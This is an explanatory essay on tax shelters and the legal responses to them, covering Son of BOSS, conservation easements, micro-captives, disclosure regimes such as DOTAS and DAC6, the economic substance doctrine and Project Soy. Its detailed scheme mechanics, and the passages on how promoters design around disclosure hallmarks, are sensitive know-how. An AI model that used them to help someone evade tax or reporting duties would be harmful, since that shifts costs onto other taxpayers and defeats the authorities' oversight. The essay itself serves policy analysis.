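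A $10 million distribution should have lowered the partnership's basis in the stock to zero. But the promoters subtracted the bank loan from the value of the securities and treated the distribution as zero, although everyone understood that the corporation would repay the loan from other assets. The partnership therefore still claimed a $10 million basis in the worthless stock, and a $10 million loss when it disposed of it.

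The IRS declared that neither this arrangement nor "any similar arrangement" produced a deductible loss. Eight months later, in Notice 2000-44, it described two more schemes, which became known as Son of BOSS. These inflated the basis of a partnership interest instead of corporate stock.

In the first version, a taxpayer received $30 million from a bank under a loan agreement that gave the principal as only $20 million and made up the difference with a very high interest rate. She put the cash into a partnership, which took over the loan. When a partnership takes over a partner's debt, that partner's basis falls by the amount of the debt. She subtracted only the stated $20 million and claimed a basis of $10 million, though the cash and the loan cancelled out.

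In the second version, she bought options for $10 million, sold nearly identical options to somebody else for slightly less, and transferred both positions to the partnership. She claimed that her basis included the cost of the options she had bought, and that she did not have to subtract her obligation under the ones she had sold because it depended on future prices and might never fall due. The earlier example of a faulty partnership rule relied on the same gap.

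| Scheme | What the taxpayer put in | What the basis calculation left out | Basis claimed | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | $10 million for stock | $10 million of securities received back | $10 million | About zero |
| Son of BOSS, loan | $30 million in cash | $10 million of the debt | $10 million | About zero |
| Son of BOSS, options | Options costing $10 million | Obligation of almost $10 million | $10 million | About zero |

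When the taxpayer sold her interest, she claimed a loss of $10 million. If she also had a $10 million capital gain, perhaps from selling her company, the loss saved her $2 million in tax at the 20 percent rate. According to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2000), some promoters also told clients to run the gain and the loss through the same trust and report only the small difference, so that an examiner would see neither. The IRS warned that hiding gains this way could be a crime.

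The sequence looks like a search moving to the nearest unblocked strategy, although the dates fit that pattern less neatly than the name "Son of BOSS" suggests. The IRS (2005) said that promoters had sold Son of BOSS in the late 1990s as well as in 2000, so some buyers must have bought it before the BOSS notice appeared. Nobody has established how many moved from one shelter to the other. The notice clearly did not stop promoters from selling a close relative of the scheme it described, even though it claimed to cover similar arrangements.

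Notice 2000-44 made Son of BOSS a listed transaction, but at the time only corporate participants had to report listed transactions, and most buyers were rich individuals. The Treasury Department extended the reporting duty to individuals in 2002. It also closed the gap in the basis rules with regulations retroactive to October 1999. Courts disagreed about whether the department could backdate them.

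### Settlements, prosecutions and *Home Concrete*

In May 2004 the IRS offered a settlement to buyers of the Son of Boss shelter. They had to give up the whole loss they had claimed and, unless they had already disclosed the deal, pay a penalty of 10 or 20 percent. Anyone who refused faced a 40 percent penalty. The IRS's *Strong Response to "Son of Boss" Settlement Initiative* (2004) estimated that buyers had understated their tax by more than $6 billion, before interest and penalties.

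By March 2005, 1,165 people had paid $3.2 billion in the Son of Boss settlement. The typical payment was almost $1 million, and one person paid over $100 million. The IRS had identified about 1,800 buyers from client lists obtained through litigation and from its investigations of promoters. Requiring participants to report the shelter might have identified many of them earlier. The final total was about $4 billion, according to Financial Advisor's *Tax Problems Plague Son of Boss Participants*. Because that includes interest and penalties, the government recovered well under two-thirds of the estimated tax through the settlement.

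In July 2005 the IRS counted about 750 people who had refused the offer or did not qualify, and more than 100 cases were in court, according to its *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative* (2005). Prosecutors meanwhile pursued the sellers. The accounting firm KPMG, which had sold a version based on the inflated loan, admitted criminal wrongdoing in August 2005 and agreed to pay $456 million to avoid prosecution. In 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against thirteen former KPMG partners and employees because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying the defendants' legal fees. Paul Daugerdas, a lawyer who had designed and sold shelters of this kind, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014.

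Some buyers escaped because the IRS reached them too late. The IRS usually has three years to assess more tax, but it has six if a taxpayer omits more than 25 percent of her gross income from a return. A woman who sells an asset for $10 million and falsely reports a basis of $10 million has reported the sale but shown no gain. In *Home Concrete* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that overstating basis in this way is not an omission, so the three-year limit applied. The Court followed its 1958 decision on similar wording and rejected a newer Treasury regulation. SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Home Concrete & Supply, LLC* notes that the ruling put a large group of taxpayers in similar deals beyond the IRS's reach. Congress reversed the rule in 2015, but only for returns that were still open or filed later.

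### Syndicated conservation easements

A landowner can donate a conservation easement, a permanent restriction on developing her land, to a land trust or a public body and deduct the amount by which it lowers the land's value. Congress created the deduction to protect land, and many donors use it as intended.

Promoters turned the deduction for conservation easements into a shelter by selling shares in it. Suppose a partnership buys rural land for $1 million, and investors pay $4 million for almost all of the partnership. The other $3 million covers fees and the promoter's profit. An appraiser says the land could hold a resort and is worth $18.5 million, but would be worth only $500,000 without the right to build. The partnership donates an easement giving up that right and deducts the $18 million difference.

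An investor who paid $100,000 deducts $450,000. At a tax rate of 37 percent, she saves $166,500, a profit of $66,500 on a supposed gift. If the land was worth the $1 million the partnership had just paid for it, her share of the deduction could not exceed $25,000, which would save her $9,250.

In December 2016 the IRS listed these deals in Notice 2017-10, which covered partnerships whose promotional materials offered investors a deduction of at least 2.5 times their investment. Some critics complained that the IRS never explained the multiple, and that an investor gains little or nothing at this level. They are partly right about the gain. At the 2016 top rate of 39.6 percent, such a deduction saved 99 cents of federal tax for each dollar invested, and at 37 percent it saves 92.5 cents. But an investor who also pays state income tax can still come out ahead. The critics' point also helps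 justify the threshold, since it is close to where the shelter stops being profitable.

The business continued after the notice. A Senate committee published an investigation of it in August 2020, and Congress limited the deduction in December 2022. A partnership now gets no deduction for an easement if it claims more than 2.5 times the partners' "relevant basis", roughly the part of their investment that went into the land. In the example, that basis might be $1 million, so the partnership could claim $2.5 million, subject to the usual rules on valuation, but would lose the entire deduction if it claimed $2.6 million.

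Unlike the listing, this limit removes most of the reward. At a 37 percent rate, a deduction of $2.5 million saves the investors $925,000, but they have paid $4 million. The statute has exceptions for family partnerships, historic buildings and partnerships that wait three years. The three-year wait is an obstacle for the typical buyer, who wants the deduction this year. Because of the exception for historic buildings, the IRS has to contest those valuations one by one. Berry (2026), in *Tax Court Tears Down Deductions for Historic Structure Easements*, reports a recent case that the IRS won.

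The obvious variant is to donate the land outright. The tax rules for such a gift differ somewhat, for example in how much a donor can deduct in one year, but an inflated appraisal works the same way. When the IRS replaced the notice with a regulation in October 2024, it declared that outright donations of land by these partnerships were substantially similar to easements. It did not extend the listing to artwork and other personal property, which several people had asked about during the consultation, but said it might list such deals later.

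The regulation also covers some easements that the 2022 statute permits. Even if a partnership stays within 2.5 times its partners' basis overall, an investor must report if the promotional materials offer her more than 2.5 times her own payment. If the materials offer a smaller multiple, the deal is generally not similar to the listed transaction. But if she receives at least 2.5 times her payment, the promoter is presumed to have offered her that multiple unless she shows otherwise.

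It is hard to judge how far the notice reduced these deductions. Commenters asked the IRS how many syndicated deals there had been, how much investors had deducted and how the court cases had ended. The IRS declined to provide the figures and argued that they were irrelevant to whether the deals were tax avoidance. The disputes have continued. In June 2026 the IRS made another settlement offer, which CPA Practice Advisor's *The IRS's "New" Syndicated Conservation Easement Settlement Offer* (2026) called "deja vu". According to Bramwell's *IRS to Open Office of Conservation Easements* (2026), about 1,100 cases were pending that August, and the agency announced a separate office for them.

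### The attack on the procedure

For two decades the IRS listed transactions by publishing a notice, which took effect at once. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them before it issues a binding rule. Taxpayers who faced penalties for not reporting the transactions began to argue that the notices were binding rules and that the IRS had skipped these steps.

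The first obstacle to challenging these notices was a statute that bars suits to prevent the collection of a tax. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed CIC Services, an adviser to small insurance companies, to challenge a reporting notice without first violating it. In March 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a listing of certain life insurance trusts in *Mann Construction*, holding that Congress had not exempted listings from the usual procedure. CIC Services won its own case the same month. In November the Tax Court applied the same reasoning to Notice 2017-10 in *Green Valley Investors*, and a second appeals court agreed in *Green Rock* (2024).

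These rulings removed the penalties for failing to report the deductions, but did not make the deductions valid. The IRS began to reissue its listings as regulations.

| Subject | Original notice | Regulation proposed | Regulation final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation easements | December 2016 | December 2022 | October 2024 |
| Micro-captive insurers | November 2016 | April 2023 | January 2025 |
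| Charitable remainder annuity trusts | None | March 2024 | July 2026 |

The last row shows how long a new listing takes when the IRS follows the full procedure from the start. The trusts in that row pay donors an annuity for some years and leave the remainder to charity. The IRS objects to a version that supposedly eliminates taxable gains, and it took over two years to list that version. The IRS listed Son of BOSS only eight months after the BOSS notice.

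### Micro-captives and the need for evidence

A captive is an insurance company that belongs to the business it insures. The business deducts the premiums it pays. If the premiums stay below a certain amount, the captive can choose to pay tax only on its investment income, so nobody pays tax on the premiums. A manufacturer that pays its captive $1 million saves $370,000 if its owners pay tax at 37 percent. This benefit is legitimate if the captive provides real insurance, but the arrangement is a shelter if the captive charges too much for unlikely risks, seldom pays a claim and lends the money back to the owners.

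The IRS used the loss ratio, roughly claims divided by premiums, as a proxy for real insurance. It first proposed to list captives with ratios below 65 percent. EY's *Final regulations on micro-captive transactions identify listed transactions and transactions of interest* (2025) explains that the final version narrowed this category to captives that had a ratio below 30 percent, had operated for at least ten years, and had passed untaxed premiums back to the owners or their businesses, for instance as a loan.

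The IRS put captives with a loss ratio below 60 percent, or with that kind of financing, into a milder category called transactions of interest. Their owners also have to report, but the IRS has not concluded that they are avoiding tax, and the penalties for not reporting are lower. A company that insures a factory against earthquakes may collect premiums for ten years without a claim, so its loss ratio is zero even if the policy and the price are reasonable.

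Two federal courts reached different conclusions about the listing in the spring of 2026. In Tennessee, CIC Services lost its challenge to the new regulations. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Win in Micro-Captive Insurance Case Not End of Legal Road* reports that the judge thought the regulations went beyond the statute on captives, but upheld them because they did not take away anyone's tax benefit. The dispute has since moved to the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that decided *Mann Construction*.

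In April a judge in Texas upheld the milder category but struck down the listing, in a case brought by the manufacturer Drake Plastics. Current Federal Tax Developments' *U.S. District Court Splits Its Ruling on Micro-Captive Disclosure Mandates* explains that Congress allowed the IRS to demand reports of any transaction with a "potential" for tax avoidance, but defined a listed transaction as a tax avoidance transaction, without the word "potential." The judge therefore concluded that the IRS could list the category only if more than half the captives in it were avoiding tax. The IRS had described typical features of abusive captives, but it had not shown how many captives had those features or how many of them were abusive.

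Both sides have appealed to the Fifth Circuit. Unless that court reverses the ruling, no micro-captive anywhere in the country counts as a listed transaction, as Flaster Greenberg's *Micro-Captive Insurance Companies Not Listed Transactions* advises clients. Another Texas court upheld the milder category in June 2026, so most owners must still report. The IRS can also challenge a captive's deductions directly, as it did in *Patel*, a case about the economic substance doctrine.

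### Variation and overbreadth

Listing seems to have worked better against Son of BOSS than against easements. The IRS dates the sales of Son of BOSS to 2000 and earlier, whereas the easement business continued for about six years after its listing. A likely reason is that every Son of BOSS buyer relied on the same legal argument, which the IRS could reject for all of them at once. An easement investor claims a deduction that Congress approved, and the dispute is over the value of one piece of land. She can report the deal, keep the deduction and wait for an audit. In the model of substitution, listing raises the cost of her strategy, c(s), but doesn't change the sheltered income, L(s), which the 2022 statute reduced.

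The "substantially similar" clause is useful against small changes such as donating land outright. Under an ordinary patch, promoters could have used that variant until Congress or the IRS wrote another rule. But the clause is vague enough to worry people who have done nothing wrong. Land trusts worried about accepting easements, and the captive managers in the *Drake Plastics* case argued that the label drove clients away from legitimate insurance. The IRS reduced the uncertainty by fixing the 2.5 multiple as a firm line and excluding artwork, but this also lets promoters see exactly what remains outside. The multiple is the safer concession because an investor who stays below it gives up most of the profit, while a promoter who switches from land to paintings may give up very little.

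The slower procedure does less harm than its length might suggest, because a listing still reaches any deal whose tax year is open. But when a proposal stays public for two years, promoters can read the draft description while they design their next product, and some tax years close before the rule is final. The Texas ruling may add to the delay. The IRS needs figures on all transactions of a given type to show that most of them avoid tax, and much of that information comes from the reports that a listing is meant to produce. If the Fifth Circuit agrees with the ruling, the agency may have to start with the milder category, collect reports for a few years and only then list the scheme.

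## Mandatory disclosure of avoidance schemes

The IRS can list a scheme only after finding it. Under a mandatory disclosure rule, promoters or users must describe to the tax authority any scheme with certain features, which tax lawyers call hallmarks, even if no official has heard of it. The authority can demand the description before deciding whether the scheme works, and reporting a scheme is not an admission that it fails.

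The main benefit of mandatory disclosure is that the legislature can close schemes sooner. Suppose a promoter sells a scheme to 50 clients a month and it saves each of them £100,000 in tax. If officials discover the scheme in tax returns and the legislature closes it after three years, the clients have avoided £180 million. If the promoter reports it at launch and the legislature closes it six months later, they have avoided £30 million. The promoter also has only six months to recover the cost of designing the scheme, so some schemes are no longer worth designing.

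In February 2012 the British government blocked two schemes that Barclays had disclosed. One was meant to free the bank from tax on the profit it made by buying back its own debt at a discount. The government backdated its block on that scheme to the previous December and said that the two measures together protected over £500 million.

### Three systems and a template

Congress made promoters register shelters in 1984, but the current American system dates from 2000. Britain followed in 2004 with the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, drew on such systems for a template, *Mandatory Disclosure Rules, Action 12* (2015). The template was part of BEPS, the OECD's project against profit shifting by multinationals, and lets each country choose who reports, what they report and when.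 The European Union then adopted DAC6, part of its directive on cooperation between tax authorities, and reporting began in July 2020.

| | United States | Britain (DOTAS) | European Union (DAC6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Taxpayer and adviser | Usually the promoter | Usually the adviser or another intermediary |
| When | Taxpayer with the tax return, adviser after the end of the quarter | Within five working days of offering the scheme | Within 30 days of offering it or of its being ready to use |
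| What triggers the duty | Any one of five categories | A hallmark, if a tax advantage is a main benefit | A hallmark, in many cases only if a tax advantage is a main benefit |

One of the five American categories is the listed transaction. The other four are:

- Confidential transactions, in which an adviser who receives at least a minimum fee restricts what the client may reveal about the tax treatment. The minimum is $250,000 for corporate clients and $50,000 for most others.
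- Transactions with contractual protection, in which the client can recover fees if the tax benefits fail, or pays only if they succeed.
- Loss transactions, in which an individual claims a loss of at least $2 million in one year, or a corporation at least $10 million.
- Transactions of interest, the milder category that includes some micro-captives.

The loss category applies even without a promoter or a suspicious contract, and it would have covered a typical Son of BOSS buyer. The IRS exempts losses on many assets whose basis is the cash the owner paid, to spare people with ordinary losses.

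In Britain, the duty to disclose a scheme sometimes falls on the user instead of the promoter. HMRC's *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics explanatory guidance* gives three cases: the user devised the scheme, the promoter is based abroad, or legal privilege prevents the promoter from giving HMRC the information.

HMRC gives each disclosed scheme a reference number, which the promoter passes on to clients, who enter it on their tax returns. HMRC can then find the scheme's users without examining every return. The number does not mean HMRC approves of the scheme. Under a 2021 law, HMRC can also assign a number to a scheme it suspects someone should have disclosed. The IRS and EU countries issue reference numbers too, and EU tax authorities share disclosure reports through a central directory.

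### Designing around a hallmark

Some hallmarks describe how a promoter does business rather than how a scheme saves tax, so they can apply to schemes that nobody in government has thought of. Promoters can change how they do business, but doing so usually puts them at some disadvantage.

Confidentiality is one such hallmark. A promoter can avoid it by deleting the clause that forbids clients to discuss the scheme, but then rivals can copy the idea. When the United States adopted a broad version of this hallmark in 2003, lawyers began adding a sentence to ordinary commercial contracts that allowed everyone to disclose the tax treatment. Within the year, the Treasury Department narrowed the rule. It now applies only above a minimum fee, which is $50,000 for an individual client, so a promoter who charges $49,000 can keep the scheme secret without triggering the hallmark.

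Another hallmark covers fees that depend on the tax saved. A promoter can charge a fixed price instead, but may then find it harder to charge rich clients more or to persuade doubtful ones. The British rule depends on whether a promoter could reasonably be expected to obtain a premium fee for such a scheme from an experienced client, regardless of how the promoter actually charges. The British confidentiality test similarly depends on whether a promoter would want to keep the scheme secret. These hypothetical tests are harder to avoid by redrafting a contract, but a promoter can more easily claim to have interpreted them differently.

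The third hallmark covers standardised products, which clients can buy with little change to the documents. A promoter can avoid it by having lawyers tailor the documents to each client, but this makes the scheme slower and more expensive to sell and so may reduce the number of buyers. Language models that draft contracts cheaply would presumably reduce the delay and expense.

### Why British disclosures fell

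HMRC received 587 disclosures in 2004–05, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013), but only 121 in the year to September 2012 and 77 in the following year. For direct taxes alone, Taxation (2013) reported 17 disclosures in the half-year to September 2013, down from 32 in the previous half-year. A later article in Taxation said that HMRC had received none since January 2021.

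The fall could mean that there was less avoidance or that promoters were reporting less of it. The early part looks more like a real decline, because it came before 2014, when Parliament gave promoters a strong new reason not to report. Most of the fall had already happened by 2009–10, when the count was 116, according to the article in Taxation. The article also says that mainstream firms have moved away from schemes, and calls DOTAS a critical factor, though not the only one. Some of the 587 may also have been schemes that promoters were already selling when the rules began.

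The fall to zero looks more like a decline in reporting. In 2014 Parliament allowed HMRC to demand disputed tax before a court had ruled, and one of the three conditions was that the scheme fell under DOTAS. Disclosure therefore exposed a promoter's clients to an immediate bill. The British government's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* gives this as the reason promoters stopped disclosing disguised remuneration schemes, which pay workers in a form that supposedly isn't taxable income, such as a loan nobody expects them to repay. Promoters disclosed between 5 and 26 of these schemes a year until 2013–14, and none in the next five years. But the number had already fallen from 26 in 2011–12 to 7 in 2012–13, which the 2014 law cannot explain.

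Promoters kept selling schemes after they stopped disclosing them. Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK* reports that by September 2022, HMRC had won 14 tribunal cases over failure to disclose and had assigned numbers to 19 suspected schemes. *Taxation* describes the remaining business as "underground" and says that its promoters disclose only when a tribunal orders them to. DOTAS seems to have helped push out firms that cared about their standing with HMRC, and the remaining promoters then disclosed almost nothing. Britain changed its penalties for non-disclosure in 2026.

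The number of disclosures would be a poor measure of avoidance even if everyone reported. In its statistics, HMRC counts several notifications of the same scheme as one disclosure, so a scheme with a single user counts as much as one with thousands.

### Too many reports in Europe

DAC6 has had the opposite problem. By the end of 2025, authorities had received 79,274 reports on more than 60,000 arrangements, according to the European Commission's *Council Directive on administrative cooperation in the field of taxation (recast)* (2026). The DAC6 hallmarks fall into five categories. Category A covers generic features such as confidentiality, B known tax techniques, C certain cross-border transactions, D hidden ownership and attempts to escape the exchange of information, and E prices charged within a corporate group.

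| Hallmark in category A | Reports since July 2020 |
|---|---|
| A1, confidentiality | 19,256 |
| A2, fees linked to the tax saving | 704 |
| A3, standardised documents or structures | 33,785 |

Tax authorities told the Commission that advisers often filed A1 reports as a precaution because a contract contained a standard confidentiality clause unrelated to tax. The authorities also found the wording of A3 too vague. The low figure for A2 could mean that advisers have stopped charging such fees, but businesses told the Commission that many countries already prohibit them.

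Precautionary reporting makes sense for an adviser. The Commission puts the cost of a report at about €5,000. If the penalty for a missing report is €50,000, filing is cheaper whenever the chance of a penalty exceeds 10 percent. Since the client usually bears the cost of the report, the adviser may file even when the risk is much lower. The "main benefit" test was supposed to filter out harmless deals, but countries interpret it differently, and 77 percent of reports cite hallmarks that depend on it.

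Excess reports make the useful ones harder to find. Four countries that account for 75 percent of all DAC6 reporting said category A reports did little to help them detect avoidance and took a lot of work to process. The Commission's evaluation of the whole directive, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), found under-reporting as well as over-reporting. It also found that much of the information arrived as free text, and that authorities often could not tell which countries outside the EU were involved.

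### Lawyers and their clients

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, so a lawyer who helps design a scheme may be unable to report it. DAC6 let countries excuse such lawyers from reporting, but the lawyers then had to tell any other intermediary in the deal that it had to report. Belgian bar associations objected that this message would itself reveal that the client had consulted a lawyer.

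The EU's Court of Justice agreed in December 2022, in *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*. In July 2024, in *Belgian Association of Tax Lawyers*, it refused to extend the same protection to other advisers, such as accountants who can represent clients in some tax cases. Lawyers must still tell their clients that the clients have a duty to report. The authorities can therefore still get the information, but in some cases only from the taxpayer using the scheme. Taxpayers already file about a third of DAC6 reports.

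### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

The Commission's 2025 evaluation estimated that the directive as a whole brings in about €6.8 billion a year. Of this, €1.2 billion comes from exchanging information on income and bank accounts, and €5.6 billion from multinationals' country-by-country reports of their profits and taxes. The estimate includes nothing for DAC6. When the Commission rejected calls to abolish DAC6 in 2026, it said the rules strongly discourage aggressive schemes, but it did not measure the effect.

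Research on related reporting duties gives mixed results. Since 2010, large American companies have had to tell the IRS about uncertain tax positions for which they hold a reserve in their accounts. Erin Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting for Income Taxes*, compared confidential tax returns with published accounts from before and after the rule took effect. Companies recorded smaller reserves afterward but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Some had apparently kept the tax position and changed only the accounting entry that triggered the duty.

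In *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, Preetika Joshi (2020) compared groups on either side of the €750 million revenue threshold at which country-by-country reporting becomes mandatory. She found that reporting raised effective tax rates by 1 to 2 percentage points. Because the duty to report depends on revenue, a multinational cannot easily escape it by redrafting a contract. The result therefore supports disclosure in general more than it supports hallmarks.

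### The European reform

On June 24, 2026, the Commission proposed to abolish category A and to exempt groups subject to the 15 percent global minimum tax. It argues that the minimum tax leaves these groups less reason to shift profits, though it concedes reliable evidence is not yet available. The exemption would not apply if a group received benefits that lowered its tax below 15 percent.

The Commission estimates that the exemption would save about 3,000 groups €300 million a year, and that abolishing category A would save other companies €41 million. The larger figure is weak because it assumes that each group spends €100,000 a year on DAC6, an amount borrowed from a study of another directive. The 2025 evaluation estimated that reporting under the directive that DAC6 amended costs businesses €604 million a year, of which €550 million comes from reports on bank accounts. That leaves only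 €54 million for everything else, including DAC6.

Abolishing category A would prevent many useless reports, but it would also remove the hallmarks best suited to finding new schemes. Most of the remaining hallmarks describe techniques or transactions that officials already know. A promoter who invents a different technique and sells it widely under a confidentiality agreement might no longer have to report it.

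The proposal would also delay reports. Advisers would have 90 days to report instead of 30, and the period would start only when someone took a first binding step, such as signing a contract. The Commission expects this to improve the reports. But a promoter could sign up clients for almost three months before the authorities heard of the scheme, which would lose some of the time disclosure is meant to save.

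Businesses wanted the proposal to go further. Matheson's *Recasting DAC* (2026) notes that the proposal keeps a hallmark that covers most reorganisations within corporate groups. American companies object to the extra conditions they would have to meet for the exemption, while some EU governments have doubts about exempting large groups at all. All 27 governments must agree, and Ireland, which chairs the negotiations until the end of 2026, wants a deal by then.

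## The economic substance doctrine

Disclosure and listing give the tax authority information about a scheme but leave its tax benefits in place. An American court can deny those benefits under the economic substance doctrine if the transaction has no meaningful effect, or no substantial purpose, apart from saving tax. It can do so even when the taxpayer followed the wording of the statute. Because the doctrine isn't tied to a particular scheme, as a patch is, a court can apply it to schemes that Congress never foresaw. Britain has had a general anti-abuse rule with a similar aim since 2013.

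### From *Gregory* to a split among the courts

In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), Judge Jones traces the doctrine to *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another business. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money, but if her company had handed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it six days after creating it, which gave her the shares. She then sold them and reported only a capital gain. The statute exempted transfers made under a "plan of reorganization", and she had followed its wording.

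The Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits. But it held that Congress had not meant this kind of transfer when it exempted reorganisations. The new company had done no business, and nobody had intended it to do any.

In *Knetsch* (1960), the Supreme Court denied a deduction for interest on loans from which the borrower could gain nothing except the deduction. It upheld a sale and leaseback in *Frank Lyon* (1978) because business and regulatory pressures had shaped the deal and it involved a genuine outside party.

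Lower courts turned these decisions into two tests: whether the transaction had a real economic effect apart from tax, and whether the taxpayer had a business purpose. The Fifth Circuit required a transaction to pass both, while some other courts accepted either.

| Real effect | Business purpose | Courts requiring both | Courts accepting either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Benefit allowed | Benefit allowed |
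| Yes | No | Benefit denied | Benefit allowed |
| No | Yes | Benefit denied | Benefit allowed |
| No | No | Benefit denied | Benefit denied |

The Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, rejected a rigid two-part test and weighed the facts as a whole. The Tax Court follows the appeals court for the taxpayer's region, so it could rule differently on identical deals by taxpayers in different regions.

### Who controls the subsidiary

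A shelter of the late 1990s let companies deduct the same costs twice. Suppose a company expects to pay $95 million for its employees' health care over the next decade. It gives a subsidiary $100 million in cash and the duty to pay these costs, in exchange for shares worth $5 million. The company claims a basis of $100 million in the shares, under an exception in the tax code for certain costs that nobody has yet deducted. It sells the shares for $5 million and reports a loss of $95 million. The subsidiary then deducts the $95 million again as it pays the bills.

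Congress closed this gap only for exchanges after October 18, 1999. The toolmaker Black & Decker and the bank Wells Fargo had set up their deals in 1998, so the government relied on the economic substance doctrine to challenge them.

Courts often judge a deal's substance by forecasting its costs and benefits without the tax savings. These forecasts depend heavily on assumptions that experts choose for the trial, sometimes many years after the deal. Borek, Frattarelli and Hart (2014), in *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning*, suggest also asking whether the deal changed who was in control. Their test comes from the economic theory of the firm. No contract covers every future event, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. If an electricity company buys the coal mine next door, the purchase has a real effect, because the company can now order the mine to supply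 cleaner coal instead of bargaining for it. If a reorganisation leaves the same people in charge, they could probably have achieved any business benefit without it.

Black & Decker put $561 million in cash and $560 million of expected health costs into a subsidiary, then sold the shares to a retired executive for $1 million. The subsidiary did real work, proposing many savings, from higher co-payments to help for smokers who wanted to quit. But Black & Decker chose six of its eight directors, and the company's head of human resources had to approve every board decision. Black & Decker could have made the same savings itself and avoided nearly $3 million in fees.

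The trial judge ruled for the company because of the subsidiary's activity. In 2006 an appeals court reversed, holding that the transaction itself had to offer a reasonable prospect of some benefit besides tax savings. The parties then settled. Wells Fargo, which had kept over 99 percent of the votes in its subsidiary, lost at trial and again on appeal in 2013. It had argued that the new structure allowed it to pay managers for better results, but the trial court found that it could have paid the same bonuses without the deal.

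Hart testified for the government in this litigation, and his co-authors also worked on its side. They offer the control test as a supplement to forecasts, since a deal can shift control and still make no sense before tax. They also assume that a transaction deserves its tax benefits only if it would be worth doing without them, which doesn't fit provisions through which Congress deliberately rewards deals that would otherwise lose money.

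### The 2010 statute

Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o), partly because the courts were split. It was also responding to a 2004 trial court decision in *Coltec*, a case about the same double-deduction shelter. The judge said that using the doctrine against a taxpayer who had complied with the code would violate the separation of powers. An appeals court vacated that decision, but Congress worried that other judges might agree with it. The House committee's report also argued that written rules cannot settle the right result for every transaction someone might devise.

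The main argument against codification was that promoters would design shelters to meet a written test. If the law requires a profit, they can add just enough profit to pass. A vaguer doctrine makes it harder for them to know what will pass. Codification could also encourage the IRS to challenge ordinary business decisions, especially if Congress attached a penalty.

Section 7701(o) requires a transaction to pass two tests. Apart from federal income tax effects, the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it. For individuals, the section covers only business and investment transactions.

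The section also lets a taxpayer rely on expected pre-tax profit only if the present value of that profit, after fees, is substantial compared with the present value of the tax benefits. Suppose a deal is expected to earn $3 million before tax, incur $2.5 million in fees and save $20 million in tax. The profit after fees is $500,000, or 2.5 percent of the tax saving, which is unlikely to be enough. Federal Tax Procedure Blog (2026), by the lawyer Jack Townsend, explains that this rule was meant to exclude claims based on remote chances of profit. A company also cannot give an improvement in its published accounts as its purpose if the improvement comes from the tax saving.

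Congress did not define "substantial" as a percentage, so promoters have no number to aim at. They can still add genuine investments to a scheme until its profit looks large enough, but the client then has to tie up money and risk losing it, which raises c(s) in the model of substitution.

The penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. As the law firm Proskauer notes, the taxpayer cannot escape the penalty by showing reasonable cause, such as reliance on professional advice. This rule made the legal opinions that promoters supplied with their shelters much less valuable.

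The gap between the two penalty rates may be too small to make people disclose. Ignoring interest and other reporting penalties, a taxpayer who loses pays the tax plus 20 percent if she disclosed the deal, and the tax plus 40 percent if she did not. Hiding the deal therefore costs her less on average if it cuts her chance of losing by more than a seventh, for instance from 60 to 50 percent.

The IRS used its new power cautiously at first. In September 2010 it announced that it would keep deciding when the doctrine was relevant the same way it had before the statute, and that it would not publish a list of safe or unsafe transactions. Examiners of large businesses needed a senior executive's approval to propose the penalty, and from 2011 they also had to work through a long series of questions. The IRS dropped the executive approval requirement in 2022. The National Foreign Trade Council's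 *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief* (2024) argued that the 2010 announcement still bound the agency's lawyers. In November 2025, the Tax Court said it had not yet had an opportunity to examine when the codified doctrine applied.

### Project Soy

The 2017 tax act taxes American companies each year on much of the profit of foreign companies they control, through a provision known as GILTI. It also lets them deduct dividends from foreign companies. The deduction was supposed to cover only earnings that Congress had chosen to exempt from GILTI.

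But GILTI applies only if the American company still owns the foreign one on the last day of the foreign company's tax year. If it sells earlier, it can avoid GILTI on that year's earnings and still use them to claim the dividend deduction. The law also treats the gain on selling a foreign company as a dividend, up to the amount of the company's earnings. A seller that could create enough earnings shortly before the sale could therefore deduct the whole gain.

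Liberty Global, Inc. was the American arm of a British telecommunications group. Through a subsidiary, it owned 56.6 percent of a Belgian holding company, which in turn owned an operating company. The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) and its dissent describe Project Soy, the plan that Liberty Global carried out over four days in December 2018:

1. The operating company reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave the holding company a large monetary claim on it. American tax law still treated the two as one company, so the claim had no tax effect yet.
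2. The holding company bought a financing company from the operating company for $4. The financing company had lent money to the operating company, so those loans now belonged directly to the holding company's side.
3. The operating company changed its legal form and became a separate corporation for American tax. The law then treated the holding company as having exchanged the business for shares, debt and debt-like preferred stock. This produced a gain of $4.6 billion, although no outsider had bought anything.
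4. Liberty Global's subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to Liberty Global's own British parent for a $3.2 billion note, making a gain of $2.4 billion.

The district court put the earnings from the first three steps at $4.8 billion. A 56.6 percent share of that is about $2.7 billion, enough to cover the gain on the sale. Because the sale took place before December 31, Liberty Global claimed that it owed no GILTI on those earnings and could deduct the entire $2.4 billion.

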